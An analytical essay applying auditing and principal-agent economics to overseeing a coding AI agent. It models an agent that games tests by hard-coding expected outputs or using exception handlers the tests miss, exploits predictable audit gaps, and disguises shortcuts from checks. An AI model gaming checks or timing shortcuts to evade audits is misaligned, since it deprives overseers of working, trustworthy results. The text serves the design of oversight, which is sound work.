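The coding agent's overseer should audit the reports that a dishonest agent would want to make. Suppose the agent can report either that it fixed the bug or that it could not find the cause, and 30% of reports are of the second kind. An agent hiding a shortcut would claim a fix, so the overseer can skip admissions of failure. Auditing 22.2% of claimed fixes means auditing 15.6% of all tasks, which reduces the cost from 4.4 to 3.1 per task. This saving depends on the agent gaining nothing by giving up early. Otherwise,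 the agent could stop work and report that it could not find the cause, without risking an audit.

What people want determines which reports deserve suspicion. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers claimants who each want as much of a resource as possible, so they are tempted to exaggerate. The principal can audit only some of them, and the best policy is to audit at random among those whose reports exceed a cutoff.

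### Planning for the worst response

Most of this theory assumes that people who are indifferent between honesty and lying will be honest. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume the opposite. Their principal might be an agency that pays benefits based on what applicants claim about themselves. The US Supplemental Security Income programme, for example, requires applicants to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces an audit rate for each possible claim. If this policy allows more than one equilibrium among applicants, the paper judges it by the one that is worst for the agency.

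In the simplest example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim to 2 costs the applicant 4 if an audit exposes it. Lying gains 1, so it breaks even at an audit rate of one quarter. Below that rate everyone claims 2, and above it everyone tells the truth. At exactly one quarter, the agency's payoff is 0.25 in the worst case, where everyone claims 2. Just above one quarter, the payoff is close to 1.875. No rate is best, because the agency could always improve on a rate above one quarter by moving closer to it, so they look for policies that are nearly optimal.

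Because of this edge, an overseer who is unsure of the agent's gain should set the audit rate somewhat above the minimum needed to deter the expected gain. In the running example, an audit rate just above 22.2% deters an agent whose gain is exactly 1. If the gain is really 1.1, the agent takes the shortcut every time, and the overseer loses 160 per task from undetected shortcuts. Raising the audit rate to 25% would cost only 0.56 more per task and would deter an agent with a gain of up to about 1.16.

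When there are many possible claims, the agency has to choose an audit rate for each. This is easier than it looks, because applicants entitled to less than some cutoff lie and the rest tell the truth. Suppose the possible benefits are 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for a false claim caught by an audit is twice the benefit claimed. To keep everyone honest, the agency must audit just over 25% of claims to 2 and just over 33% of claims to 3. A liar then gets slightly less on average than the 1 that the lowest group gets by telling the truth. Alternatively, the agency can let the lowest group lie and audit only about 17% of claims to 3, which still keeps the middle group honest.

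The agency can therefore compare a short list of candidate policies instead of searching every combination of rates. For $m$ possible claims, the computing time grows in proportion to $m^2$. No method can improve on that growth rate, because just reading the table of what each pair of true and claimed types is worth to the agency takes that long. Das and colleagues also give a version for an agency that doesn't know how many applicants of each type to expect. The agency learns from the results of past rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

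Das and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an agency gains no advantage by waiting until all the claims are in and then raising its audit rates if suspiciously many people have asked for the maximum. The assumptions are that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of claims, and that penalties rise proportionally no faster than benefits. A fine made up of a fixed fee and a multiple of the benefit meets the second condition. Waiting doesn't help because applicants respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, and the agency could have announced those rates from the start. The rates still need to differ between claims, as in the tax example.

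The first assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Many copies of one model may respond to the same policy in the same way, and so together change the pattern of reports. The theorem doesn't settle whether an overseer should adjust its audit rates in that case.

### Predictable and unpredictable timing

An overseer of continuing work also has to decide when to audit. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality changes over time, partly in response to effort that only the firm can see. The firm profits from a reputation for quality, and a regulator can pay for inspections that make the current quality public. The regulator may want to encourage effort, to know the quality for its own sake, or both.

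Random inspections that are equally likely at every moment are the cheapest way to encourage effort. A firm that knows the date of the next inspection has little reason to make an effort just after the last one, and may tidy up only in time for the visit. Scheduled reviews are better for gathering information, because a random inspection may come when the regulator already has a good idea of the firm's quality. Restaurant hygiene programmes typically use random visits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which needs to know about faults before they cause a crash, requires aircraft checks at set intervals.

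When both aims matter, the best policy combines inspections at a fixed time with random ones. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate. Firms keep up their effort even when no inspection is possible, because in this model neglect now makes low quality at a later inspection more likely.

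Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, found a similar break after each inspection, but for a less reassuring reason. Their principal cannot commit to inspections and inspects only to learn whether the agent still deserves approval. Just after a favourable inspection, the principal has nothing to learn and stops inspecting, and the agent stops making an effort. Trust declines until the principal starts to inspect at random. After an unfavourable inspection, the relationship either breaks down or recovers through a period of full effort that ends in an inspection at a predictable time.

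Cheaper inspections can make matters worse in this model, because the principal is tempted to inspect so often that the relationship becomes less valuable to the agent, who then has less reason to work to keep it. Das and colleagues found that cheaper audits never hurt in their model, where the principal can commit.

Whether a break between audits makes sense for an AI system depends on what the audit reveals. If it reveals a lasting tendency of the model, a second audit the next day will add little information unless the model has been retrained. But an agent chooses anew on every task whether to take a shortcut, for example when handling a particular bug report. If it can predict the break, it can take shortcuts then without being caught. Later experiments examine how language models exploit known schedules.

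In other models, the best timing depends on the details of the work. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012), taxpayers start with a low income and at some point move permanently to a high one. The authority starts random audits only after a taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, studied a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings the breakthrough closer, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown.

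Predictability can also help an overseer who has too few audits to deter violations everywhere. Varas and colleagues credit Edward Lazear's 2006 work with the conclusion that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. For example, the overseer described earlier could audit only 15% of tasks, too few to deter the agent when $F=4$. If the overseer openly exempts a third of the tasks and audits the rest at about 22.5%, the agent takes shortcuts only on the exempt third. The overseer should exempt the tasks where a shortcut would do the least harm.

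## Watching the work or measuring the result, from 1979

The deterrence threshold depends on how often the overseer catches a shortcut, regardless of which check catches it. Economists who study employment have found other reasons the choice of check matters. An employer can base pay on inputs (what the worker does) or on output (what the work produces). Watching inputs corresponds to a process audit, and measuring output corresponds to an outcome check. The choice can change how the worker behaves even when both checks are equally good at exposing bad work.

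### When a second signal is worth having

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who sees the result of some work, which depends partly on luck, but not the effort behind it. A fixed wage protects the worker from bad luck but gives them no reason to work hard. Paying by result gives them a reason but exposes them to luck. Holmstrom found that adding a free signal improves on a contract that uses the result alone if and only if the signal carries information about the worker's effort that the result does not, a finding now known as the informativeness principle.

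Write $x$ for the result, $y$ for the extra signal and $a$ for the worker's action. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ splits into two factors:

$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a).$$

The action appears only in $h$, which does not contain $y$, so an employer who knows $x$ learns nothing more about $a$ from $y$. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose machine may break down because of either a part he maintains or a part he can't control. Knowing which part failed improves the contract, and he should earn more when the fault was not his.

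The same criterion applies to the coding agent. Suppose the hidden test still catches 30% of shortcuts but also fails 10% of honest fixes. The overseer can add one of two reviewers. One sees only the test report and flags 80% of failures and 10% of passes. The other reads the transcript and flags 90% of shortcuts and 5% of honest fixes, whatever the test result. For each combination of test result and reviewer's verdict, the table shows the probability after a shortcut divided by the probability after an honest fix.

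| Test result | Reviewer's verdict | Reviewer sees only the test report | Reviewer reads the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No flag | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Pass | Flag | 0.78 | 14 |
| Fail | No flag | 3 | 0.32 |
| Fail | Flag | 3 | 54 |

Flags from the test-report reviewer add nothing once the overseer knows the test result, even though they fall on 31% of shortcuts and only 17% of honest fixes. A real process audit can become just as redundant if the auditor already knows whether the code passed and lets that decide the verdict.

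Checking the process also adds nothing if the result already reveals what the agent did. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring actions when no uncertainty remains afterward about how the action led to the payoff. If hidden tests failed every shortcut and passed every honest fix, nobody would need to read transcripts to catch shortcuts.

The principle does not measure how much an informative signal is worth. Suppose a contractor supplies the coding agent and decides whether it works honestly. The contractor's satisfaction is the square root of its pay, so the contractor dislikes risk. Honest work lowers that satisfaction by 1 unit, and the contractor refuses any job that leaves it with less than 10. If the overseer could see the conduct, a flat payment of 121 would be enough. If the overseer sees only the hidden test result, it has to pay 132.25 after a pass and 42.25 after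 a failure. Honest work and shortcuts then both leave the contractor with exactly 10 on average, and the average payment for honest work is 123.25. The extra 2.25 compensates the contractor for the chance that an honest fix fails.

| What the overseer uses besides the hidden test | Average payment for honest work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 123.25 |
| A reviewer who sees only the test report | 123.25 |
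| A reviewer who reads every transcript | 121.04 |
| A reviewer who reads a random quarter of transcripts | 121.17 |

Reading a quarter of the transcripts achieves nearly all of the saving, which fits Holmstrom's remark that observing a precise signal at random is quite effective. If each transcript costs 20 to read, though, reading one in four costs 5 per task and saves only about 2. Holmstrom also mentioned checking only after a bad result, a rule that *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* found best in a variety of settings.

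These results depend on the worker disliking risk. Harris and Raviv found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, since the employer can make such an agent bear the full consequences of its actions. But a coding agent that can lose at most 1 or 4 cannot bear the full consequences of a harm of 200. With $F=1$, for example, outcome checks alone fall short of the deterrence threshold, and process audits can make up the difference even if the agent is risk-neutral.

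Holmstrom's proof also relies on a shortcut called the first-order approach, which assumes that if the worker would not gain from slightly more or slightly less effort, no other choice is better. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-agent contracts*, notes that this can fail. Switching from an honest repair to a fake one is a large change, so checking only slight changes may not rule it out. The contractor example avoids this problem because it compares the two actions directly. Later work has re-examined the result in light of this problem, including *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, which describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field.

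### Who keeps the surplus

Lazear and Rosen (1981) thought that risk generally makes it preferable to base pay on inputs, unless inputs are so hard to monitor that workers can shirk. Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, found that the choice also depends on who keeps whatever the work earns beyond the agreed payment. Watching inputs is better if the principal keeps it, and measuring output is better if the agent does.

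The difficulty in this case is that the principal cannot observe a worker's ability. Suppose a weak worker's output equals their effort, while a strong worker produces 2 more at the same effort. Effort $e$ costs the worker $e^2/8$, so the most efficient effort for both is 4. A weak worker then produces 4 at a cost of 2. The principal offers a contract that just covers this cost. A strong worker can pretend to be weak, and how much they gain depends on the arrangement.

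| | Principal measures output | Principal watches effort |
|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps the output and pays a wage of 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Worker keeps the output and pays a fee of 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the principal measures output, the strong worker delivers the expected 4 with an effort of 2. That effort costs 0.5 instead of 2, a gain of 1.5 no matter who owns the output.

If the principal watches effort, the strong worker must put in the full effort of 4 and produces 6. When the principal owns the output, the extra 2 goes to the principal and the worker gains nothing from the pretence. When the worker owns the output, the worker keeps the extra 2. This is more than the 1.5 gained by slacking, because up to the efficient level, the output is worth more than the burden of the effort that produces it. A principal who can choose both what to watch and who owns the output should therefore watch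 effort and keep the surplus, as Khalil and Lawarree concluded.

A coding agent keeps no surplus, since the repaired software belongs to the overseer. That puts it in the top row, where watching the work is better. A test that a weak system can pass cannot show that a strong system has held back, and this part of the reasoning carries over well. Other parts carry over less well. In the comparison, the two kinds of monitoring cost the same, whereas in the running example a process audit costs twenty times as much as an outcome check. The agent in the comparison also prefers less effort, but whether a model does depends on whether its training favoured doing less, for instance by rewarding short answers. A model also doesn't collect a wage that the overseer could reduce.

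The company behind the model may well keep a surplus, though. A firm that runs an AI trading system for a client, pays the client a fixed sum and keeps the remaining profit belongs in the bottom row. If the client watched how much work the system does, the firm could understate how good the system is and keep the difference, so the client does better to measure profits.

Khalil and Lawarree (2001) later showed that the principal gains by waiting until the work is done to decide which measure to check. The strong worker above can imitate a weak worker's output or a weak worker's effort, but not both at once, because he needs an effort of only 2 to produce 4, and an effort of 4 produces 6. If he doesn't know which the principal will check, he may imitate the wrong one. Waiting works best when the difference in ability is small, and it depends on the strong worker being unable to easily imitate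 everything the principal might check.

Asseyer (2015), in *Optimal monitoring in dynamic procurement contracts*, compared monitoring a supplier's actions with monitoring its circumstances. The supplier can invest early to lower its production costs, which also depend on a later shock, such as a change in input prices. A government buyer can pay to observe the investment, the shock or both. Observing both is never optimal, and observing the investment is always at least as effective as observing the shock. This is because the supplier signs the contract before it learns the shock, so the buyer can charge an upfront fee and then let the supplier decide whether to produce at a set price. The supplier then makes the right decision without the buyer seeing the shock. These results assume risk-neutral parties and perfect observation. With noisy observation or a risk-averse supplier, information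 about the shock could again be worth having, as it was for the repairman.

### Work that nobody measures

The models so far assume that the worker has only one kind of effort to give. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.

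Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let $k$ be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The best reward for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2.$$

The reward should equal the value of the effort it attracts minus the value of the effort it displaces. If the two kinds of work complement each other, $k$ is negative and the reward should exceed $B_1$. If they compete strongly enough, the best reward is zero or negative, even though the measure is perfect and the task is useful.

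Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. They proved that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. To see why, suppose the contractor has ten hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. A contractor on a fixed price is willing to split the time evenly if asked, which gives a value of 25. With any bonus for speed, the contractor spends all ten hours on speed, and the value falls to zero.

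The model assumes that the contractor is willing to split the time. People in it enjoy work up to a point, so they put in some effort even on a fixed wage, and within that limit they don't mind which task they do. Hours are also perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If nobody did careful work without a reward, removing the bonus for speed would gain nothing.

This result is consistent with the informativeness principle, even though the homeowner ignores an informative measure. Holmstrom derived the principle for a single kind of effort and contracts of any shape, whereas the 1991 model has several kinds of effort and requires pay to rise in a straight line with measured performance. Holmstrom had already noted in 1979 that an informative signal may be useless if only a limited class of contracts is allowed.

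For a coding agent, the reward for passing tests corresponds to the bonus for speed. Increasing it draws the agent away from anything the tests don't measure, such as writing readable code or fixing the underlying cause of a bug. Reducing it helps only if the agent would otherwise do that other work, which depends on its earlier training. A process audit can check some of the neglected work, but if the overseer also rewards the agent for doing well in the audit, whatever the auditor can't see becomes the new unmeasured task.

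Holmstrom and Milgrom offered two remedies that don't require better measurement. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, and should do so most where performance is hardest to measure. In their example, a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should have less freedom to do personal business at work than a salesperson on commission. An overseer could likewise block the agent's access to the test files so that it can't memorize their contents. The employer can also separate the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak incentives.

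They cited evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales performance was hard to measure. This pattern fits the theory, but firms may have other reasons to organize sales that way.

### Experts who act as expected

In the 1979 model, more information never hurts the principal. Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that it can when the agent is an expert who wants to appear capable and the principal cannot tie pay to results. The effect depends on whether the information is about the expert's action or its consequences.

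Prat's numerical example works for a fund manager who must buy or sell before the market rises or falls, each equally likely. Half of all managers are able and half are weak. An able manager always receives a "buy" signal before a rise but gets pure noise before a fall. A weak manager gets noise in both cases. Managers do not know which kind they are. If every manager followed the signal, an investor who saw both the trade and the market would form these beliefs:

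| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 2/3 likely to be able | 1/2 likely to be able |
| Manager sold | Certainly weak | 1/2 likely to be able |

Selling never makes a manager look better than buying does, and it makes the manager look much worse if the market rises. A manager with a "sell" signal therefore buys. Once everyone buys, half the trades succeed and the investor learns nothing about which managers are able.

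If the investor sees only whether the trade succeeded, the manager can best appear able by succeeding, and so follows the signal. Able managers are right three quarters of the time and weak ones half the time, so the overall success rate is 5/8. For the investor, the probability that the manager is able rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. Hiding the trades improves both the decisions and the investor's judgement of the manager.

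Prat also worked out exactly when seeing the action does harm. Let $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the chances that an able and a weak manager get a "buy" signal before a rise, and $s_a$ and $s_w$ the same chances before a fall, with $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ the averages over all managers. When rises and falls are equally likely and "buy" is the signal that reflects better on the manager, seeing the action is harmless if

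$$\frac{s_w - s_a}{r_a - r_w} \ge \frac{\bar s}{\bar r}.$$

The left side compares the able manager's advantage before a fall with the advantage before a rise. In the example, the left side is zero and the right side is 2/3. The condition would hold if able managers got a misleading "buy" signal before at most a quarter of falls, instead of half. Managers would then follow their signals even when the investor could see their trades, and the investor should look at the trades because they help in judging ability.

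Observing consequences does not lead the expert to conform in this way. Prat found that the more often the principal sees consequences, the more often the principal can also observe actions without causing conformity, because an expert who copies the expected choice risks a visible failure. He concluded that nobody should reveal a decision before its consequences are known. His evidence was suggestive at best. For example, a 1992 comparison found that US pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely.

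The model assumes that the expert cares only about the principal's opinion of their ability. A coding agent has no career, but developers train and select models according to how evaluators judge them. If the auditor marks down unfamiliar methods, an agent trained on those verdicts may learn to choose the expected diagnosis over the one its findings support. Later experiments show that written reasoning can change when developers penalize it. An auditor who looks only for definite violations, such as hard-coded test outputs, gives the agent less reason to conform. Prat advises having the consequences in view, which has to be reconciled with the earlier warning about auditors who know the test result. An overseer can do this by withholding the result from the auditor and combining it with the auditor's verdict afterwards.

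Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, reached a related conclusion for workers whose pay can depend on both inputs and output. Paying for inputs exposes workers to the least risk, but only pay based on output encourages them to make good use of knowledge that the employer lacks, so it is generally best to use both.

Miller, Mohanan and colleagues compared the two directly in an experiment in Indian maternity care, offering some providers payments for inputs and others payments for outputs. Both contracts reduced severe bleeding after birth by similar amounts, but the output payments were four times as large. Providers with different qualifications did equally well under the input contracts, while those with advanced qualifications may have done better under the output contracts, which would be consistent with Raith's argument. The difference in payments is not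 enough to determine which contract cost less to run, because the total also includes the cost of verifying inputs and outputs.

### Auditing an algorithm through an explanation

A process audit rarely shows everything about how a complex system works. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model this limit in *Unpacking the Black Box*. A regulator lets a lender design an algorithm that predicts which borrowers will default. The lender knows more about current conditions but may want to take more risk than the regulator would like. The regulator can either restrict the lender in advance to an algorithm simple enough to inspect completely, or allow any algorithm and audit it afterwards with an explanation tool that reduces it to a few numbers.

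Restricting the lender to a simple algorithm prevents distortion, but a simple algorithm adapts less well to new conditions. The regulator should therefore let the lender choose its algorithm freely when the likely distortion is small compared with the uncertainty about those conditions. An audit strengthens the case for letting the lender choose, provided it explains the right part of the algorithm.

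Suppose 30% of applicants use a large share of their available credit. The lender earns high fees from them and wants to raise their credit scores by 10 points. The regulator's loss is the average squared error in the scores. A simple algorithm would typically be off by 5 points.

| Policy | What the lender does | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction and no audit | Adds 10 points for heavy credit users | 30 |
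| Simple algorithm only | Cannot distort the scores, but predicts less well | 25 |
| Audit of average scores by past default | Adds 7 for heavy users, subtracts 3 for others | 21 |
| Audit of average scores by credit use | Leaves the scores undistorted | 0 |

The audit by past default splits applicants into those who have defaulted before and those who have not. If heavy credit use is equally common in both groups, the lender can raise some scores and lower others while keeping each group's average correct. This audit would then miss the distortion, even though it may well be the most informative way to describe the algorithm as a whole. The audit by credit use exposes the distortion because it checks scores where the lender's interests differ from the regulator's. If the simple algorithm were off by only 4 points, the restriction's loss would fall to 16, and it would do better than the audit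 by past default but not the audit by credit use.

Blattner and colleagues also found that judging the lender by outcomes alone is generally not optimal. Defaults rise in a recession even if the lender chose its algorithm honestly. A lender who expects punishment for high defaults may protect itself by rejecting every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid.

The targeted audit's perfect score depends on favourable assumptions. The regulator is assumed to audit every algorithm, to be able to judge what the scores ought to be in the conditions that arise, and to know how the lender's interests differ from hers. Failing an audit is also assumed to be ruinous for the lender. If the two sides' interests differ in more ways than the explanation has numbers, even the best-targeted audit leaves some distortion.

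An auditor of the coding agent has the same choice between a general summary and specific questions. A summary of the transcript may accurately describe hours of ordinary debugging but omit the one step where the agent copied the expected outputs. The auditor can check for this shortcut directly by asking whether the final code computes its answers and where any fixed values came from. These questions also cover the agent that copies its answer from a worked example.

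## Using both checks: the cheapest combination that deters

An overseer with both a low-effort test and a high-effort audit must decide how much to use each. If the aim is deterrence, the best choice is the combination that raises the detection probability to the threshold with the least effort. The calculations below illustrate this with the running example. They are not a published result, and different effort requirements or detection rates would change some of the rankings.

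### The two-check model

Suppose the overseer commits to running the outcome check on a share $a_O$ of tasks and the process audit on a share $a_P$, with a separate random draw for each. A shortcut escapes the outcome check with probability $1-a_Od_O$, either because the overseer didn't run the test or because the test missed it. It escapes the process audit with probability $1-a_Pd_P$. If the two checks miss independently, the detection probability is

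$$q = 1-(1-a_O d_O)(1-a_P d_P),$$

and the overseer's problem is to

$$\text{minimize}\quad a_O c_O + a_P c_P \quad\text{subject to}\quad q \ge q^*.$$

A committed overseer who reaches the threshold faces no shortcuts and pays only for the checks.

Dividing each check's cost by its detection rate gives its cost per unit of detection probability. This is $1/0.3$, or 3.3, for the outcome check and $20/0.9$, or 22.2, for the process audit. The outcome check is therefore cheaper whenever it can reach the threshold alone. With $F=4$ the threshold is 0.2, so outcome checks on two thirds of tasks are enough. They cost 0.67 per task, while reaching the same threshold with process audits costs 4.44.

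With $F=1$ the threshold is 0.5, and testing every task gives a detection probability of only 0.3. Process audits have to make up the difference:

$$1-0.7\,(1-0.9\,a_P) = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad a_P = 31.7\%.$$

This combination costs 7.35 per task. Process audits alone would cost 11.1.

| Situation | Outcome checks | Process audits | Cost per task | Cost of process audits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
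| $F=4$ | 66.7% | None | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| $F=1$ | 100% | 31.7% | 7.35 | 11.1 |
| $F=1$, and the agent can choose a shortcut that the test never catches | None | 55.6% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| $F=1$, and the audit catches only 40% | 100% | 71.4% | 15.3 | Cannot deter |
| $F=1$, and the audit catches less than 28.6% | – | – | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

In this model, the cheapest plan never runs both checks at partial rates. When tasks are drawn separately for each check, some get both, and the second check adds little if the first would have caught the shortcut anyway. Pushing one check to its limit before adding the other costs less. The overseer could also avoid the overlap by auditing a random third of tasks and testing only the rest, but with $F=1$ this would reduce the cost only from 7.35 to 7.33.

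Process audits should replace tests altogether once an audit costs less than 3 if $F=4$, or less than 4.2 if $F=1$.

In the model with $F=1$, improving the test lowers the total cost more than improving the audit does. Raising the test's detection rate from 30% to 40% lowers the total cost from 7.35 to 4.70, while raising the audit's rate from 90% to 100% lowers it only to 6.71. A test that caught half of all shortcuts would make process audits unnecessary for deterrence.

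As the audit's detection rate falls towards 28.6%, the overseer has to test and audit nearly every task to deter the shortcut, and its loss rises to about 21 per task. Below that rate, the shortcut is profitable even if the overseer checks everything, so the agent takes it every time and the overseer's loss jumps to well over 100 per task. If models' written reasoning reveals less, the detection rate could fall below this threshold even if the audit budget stays the same.

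### Shortcuts that the test cannot see

The test's 30% detection rate averages over different shortcuts, so it can mislead if the agent chooses among them. The hidden test may catch every memorized output but never a broad exception handler. An agent that responds to incentives will then choose the exception handler.

Process audits alone must deter the invisible shortcut, and these audits cost 11.1 when $F=1$ and 4.44 when $F=4$. Adding outcome checks doesn't improve deterrence, because an audit rate high enough to deter the invisible shortcut already deters the visible ones. The overseer may still want outcome checks as a way to find honest mistakes.

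Tests help deter shortcuts again if hiding a shortcut from them takes effort. Suppose $F=1$ and disguising the shortcut halves the agent's gain, from 1 to 0.5. The threshold for the disguised shortcut is then one third, so process audits on 37% of tasks deter it. Also testing 83% of tasks deters the undisguised shortcut, and the total cost is 8.2 instead of 11.1.

### Without commitment

If the overseer cannot commit, the violation rate settles at $c/(dH)$ for whichever check is in use, as in the one-shot game. With $F=4$, the rate is 1.7% under outcome checks and 11.1% under process audits, and the overseer loses 3.3 and 22.2 per task respectively. Outcome checks therefore reduce violations as well as saving money, because they are cheap enough to be worth running even when shortcuts are rare.

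The advantage disappears with $F=1$. Suppose the overseer tests every task and then decides which passing ones to audit. A passing task is less suspicious than an untested one, so the overseer will audit it only if shortcuts are more common to begin with. The violation rate settles at 15.2%, compared with 11.1% when the overseer has only process audits. The overseer's loss is about 22.2 in both cases.

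These equilibrium rates are unlikely to hold exactly. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment led inspectors to inspect less, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the theory predicts at a mixed equilibrium.

A committed overseer must also make the commitment known. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which adds audits to the theory of how people adapt to automated classifiers, notes that agents facing hidden inspections respond to what they believe the audit rate is. With $F=4$, an agent that thinks the overseer tests half of all tasks expects a detection probability of 0.15 and takes the shortcut, even if the overseer actually tests two thirds.

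### Correlated misses and false positives

The formula for $q$ assumes that the audit is as likely to catch a shortcut that passes the test as one that fails it. In practice, a subtle shortcut may be hard for both to catch. If the same language model writes the tests and reads the transcripts, it may also miss the same kinds of shortcuts in both jobs. The table shows the cost of deterrence with $F=1$ when the overseer tests every task.

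| Relation between the misses | Audit catches 90% | Audit catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The audit catches as many as possible of the shortcuts that the test misses | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Independent misses | 7.35 | 15.3 |
| The audit catches as few as possible of the shortcuts that the test misses | 7.7 | Cannot deter |

Correlation between the audit and the test matters a great deal when the audit is weak but hardly at all when it is strong, because an audit that catches 90% of shortcuts must catch most of what the test misses. A 40% audit may catch mainly what the test already catches, in which case it adds almost nothing. An overseer with such an audit should therefore find out which shortcuts it catches as well as how many.

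Penalizing false positives raises the threshold here too. Let $f$ be the chance that at least one check flags an honest task, and suppose the agent pays the full penalty for any flag. The overseer now needs

$$q \ge \frac{g+fF}{g+F}.$$

In the contractor example, the test fails 10% of honest fixes and the audit flags 5%. With those error rates and $F=4$, the overseer has to test 91% of tasks instead of 67%. With $F=1$, the cost of the cheapest combination rises from 7.35 to 9.2. If the test failed more than one honest fix in eight, testing alone could not deter the agent even with $F=4$, because more testing would catch more shortcuts but also punish too much honest work.

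Das and colleagues say their theory of optimal audit policy leaves some problems open, including how to treat audits that are noisy or reveal only part of the truth.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far we have assumed that a check that catches a shortcut also prevents the harm. But an agent that can delete a database or send money may do the damage before anyone checks its work.

Late checks deter as well as early ones if the penalty still applies and the overseer is committed to carrying them out. Without that commitment, the checks may not happen. Once it is too late to prevent harm, the overseer has no immediate reason to conduct an audit unless a bad finding would let them withhold payment or prevent a repeat.

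The timing of checks also matters if deterrence is imperfect. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut on 1% of tasks whatever the penalty, perhaps because it misunderstands the rules. With $F=4$, the table compares the cheapest policy that deters all other shortcuts with testing and auditing everything. Both policies check the work before release.

| Harm from a shortcut | Loss when testing two thirds of tasks | Loss when testing and auditing everything |
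|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3 | 21.1 |
| 20,000 | 160.7 | 35 |

When the harm is very large, the rare shortcuts that deterrence fails to stop become the main source of loss, so the overseer should check to catch them.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) explained that the law can intervene at three moments. It can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not it does harm, or punish only when harm follows. In his example, an act brings a person 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only actual harm, the person must have at least 500 to lose for the threat to deter them. If it reliably punishes the act itself, 50 is enough.

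The same reasoning supports process audits when the penalty is capped. Suppose one shortcut in ten later causes a visible failure, and the overseer penalizes the agent only after such failures. The penalty must then be at least 9 to deter a gain of 1. If it cannot exceed 4, the overseer must also find and penalize shortcuts that have not yet caused a visible failure.

Punishing acts has drawbacks too. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski found that punishing acts and punishing harm deter risk-neutral offenders equally well in their simple model, but that punishing acts means punishing more people. Punishing acts also requires the authority to know which acts are dangerous. In Shavell's example, a regulator who cannot judge the risk of an exposed live wire does better to wait and see whether it hurts anyone. An auditor who doesn't understand an agent's method is in a similar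 position.

When punishment is too weak or too unlikely, Shavell favours prevention. It is easier to fence a reservoir than to catch the people who pollute it. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be an account that can read the production database but not delete from it. This restriction works even on an agent that doesn't respond to incentives.

### Audits after a bad result

The overseer can use failed tests to choose which tasks get a process audit, instead of choosing them at random. Keep $F=4$ and the false positive rates above, and suppose the overseer tests 75% of tasks, reads the transcript whenever a test fails, and penalizes the agent only if the audit confirms a shortcut.

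| Policy with $F=4$ | Cost per task | Share of honest tasks penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize every failed test | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| Audit every failed test and penalize confirmed shortcuts | 2.3 | 0.4% |
| Audit tasks at random | 4.7 | 1.2% |

The outcome-triggered audit takes more than twice as much effort as relying on the test alone, but it almost eliminates wrongful penalties. It also takes less effort than random process audits, because the test identifies the tasks where an audit is most likely to find a problem.

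Accountants had studied such triggers long before. A business compares actual costs with its budget and investigates some of the differences, called variances. If the only question is whether something has gone wrong, the manager should investigate when the likely saving exceeds the cost of investigating. Baiman and Demski (1980) added an employee who anticipates the investigations. They found that investigating selected variances improves the employee's incentives, but that the best policy is far subtler than it would be if the employee did not react.

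In Ronald Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, checking only after a bad result means investigating if and only if output falls below a critical level. The earlier example of a contractor who demands extra pay for risk helps explain why this rule works. Each policy below spends 2 per task on reading transcripts.

| Transcripts read | Saving in average payment |
|---|---|
| Every failed test | 2.2 |
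| A random tenth of all tasks | 1.8 |
| The same number of passing tasks | 1.5 |

Only the audits of failed tests save more than they cost. They protect an honest contractor who was unlucky, so the overseer can pay the contractor less for bearing risk.

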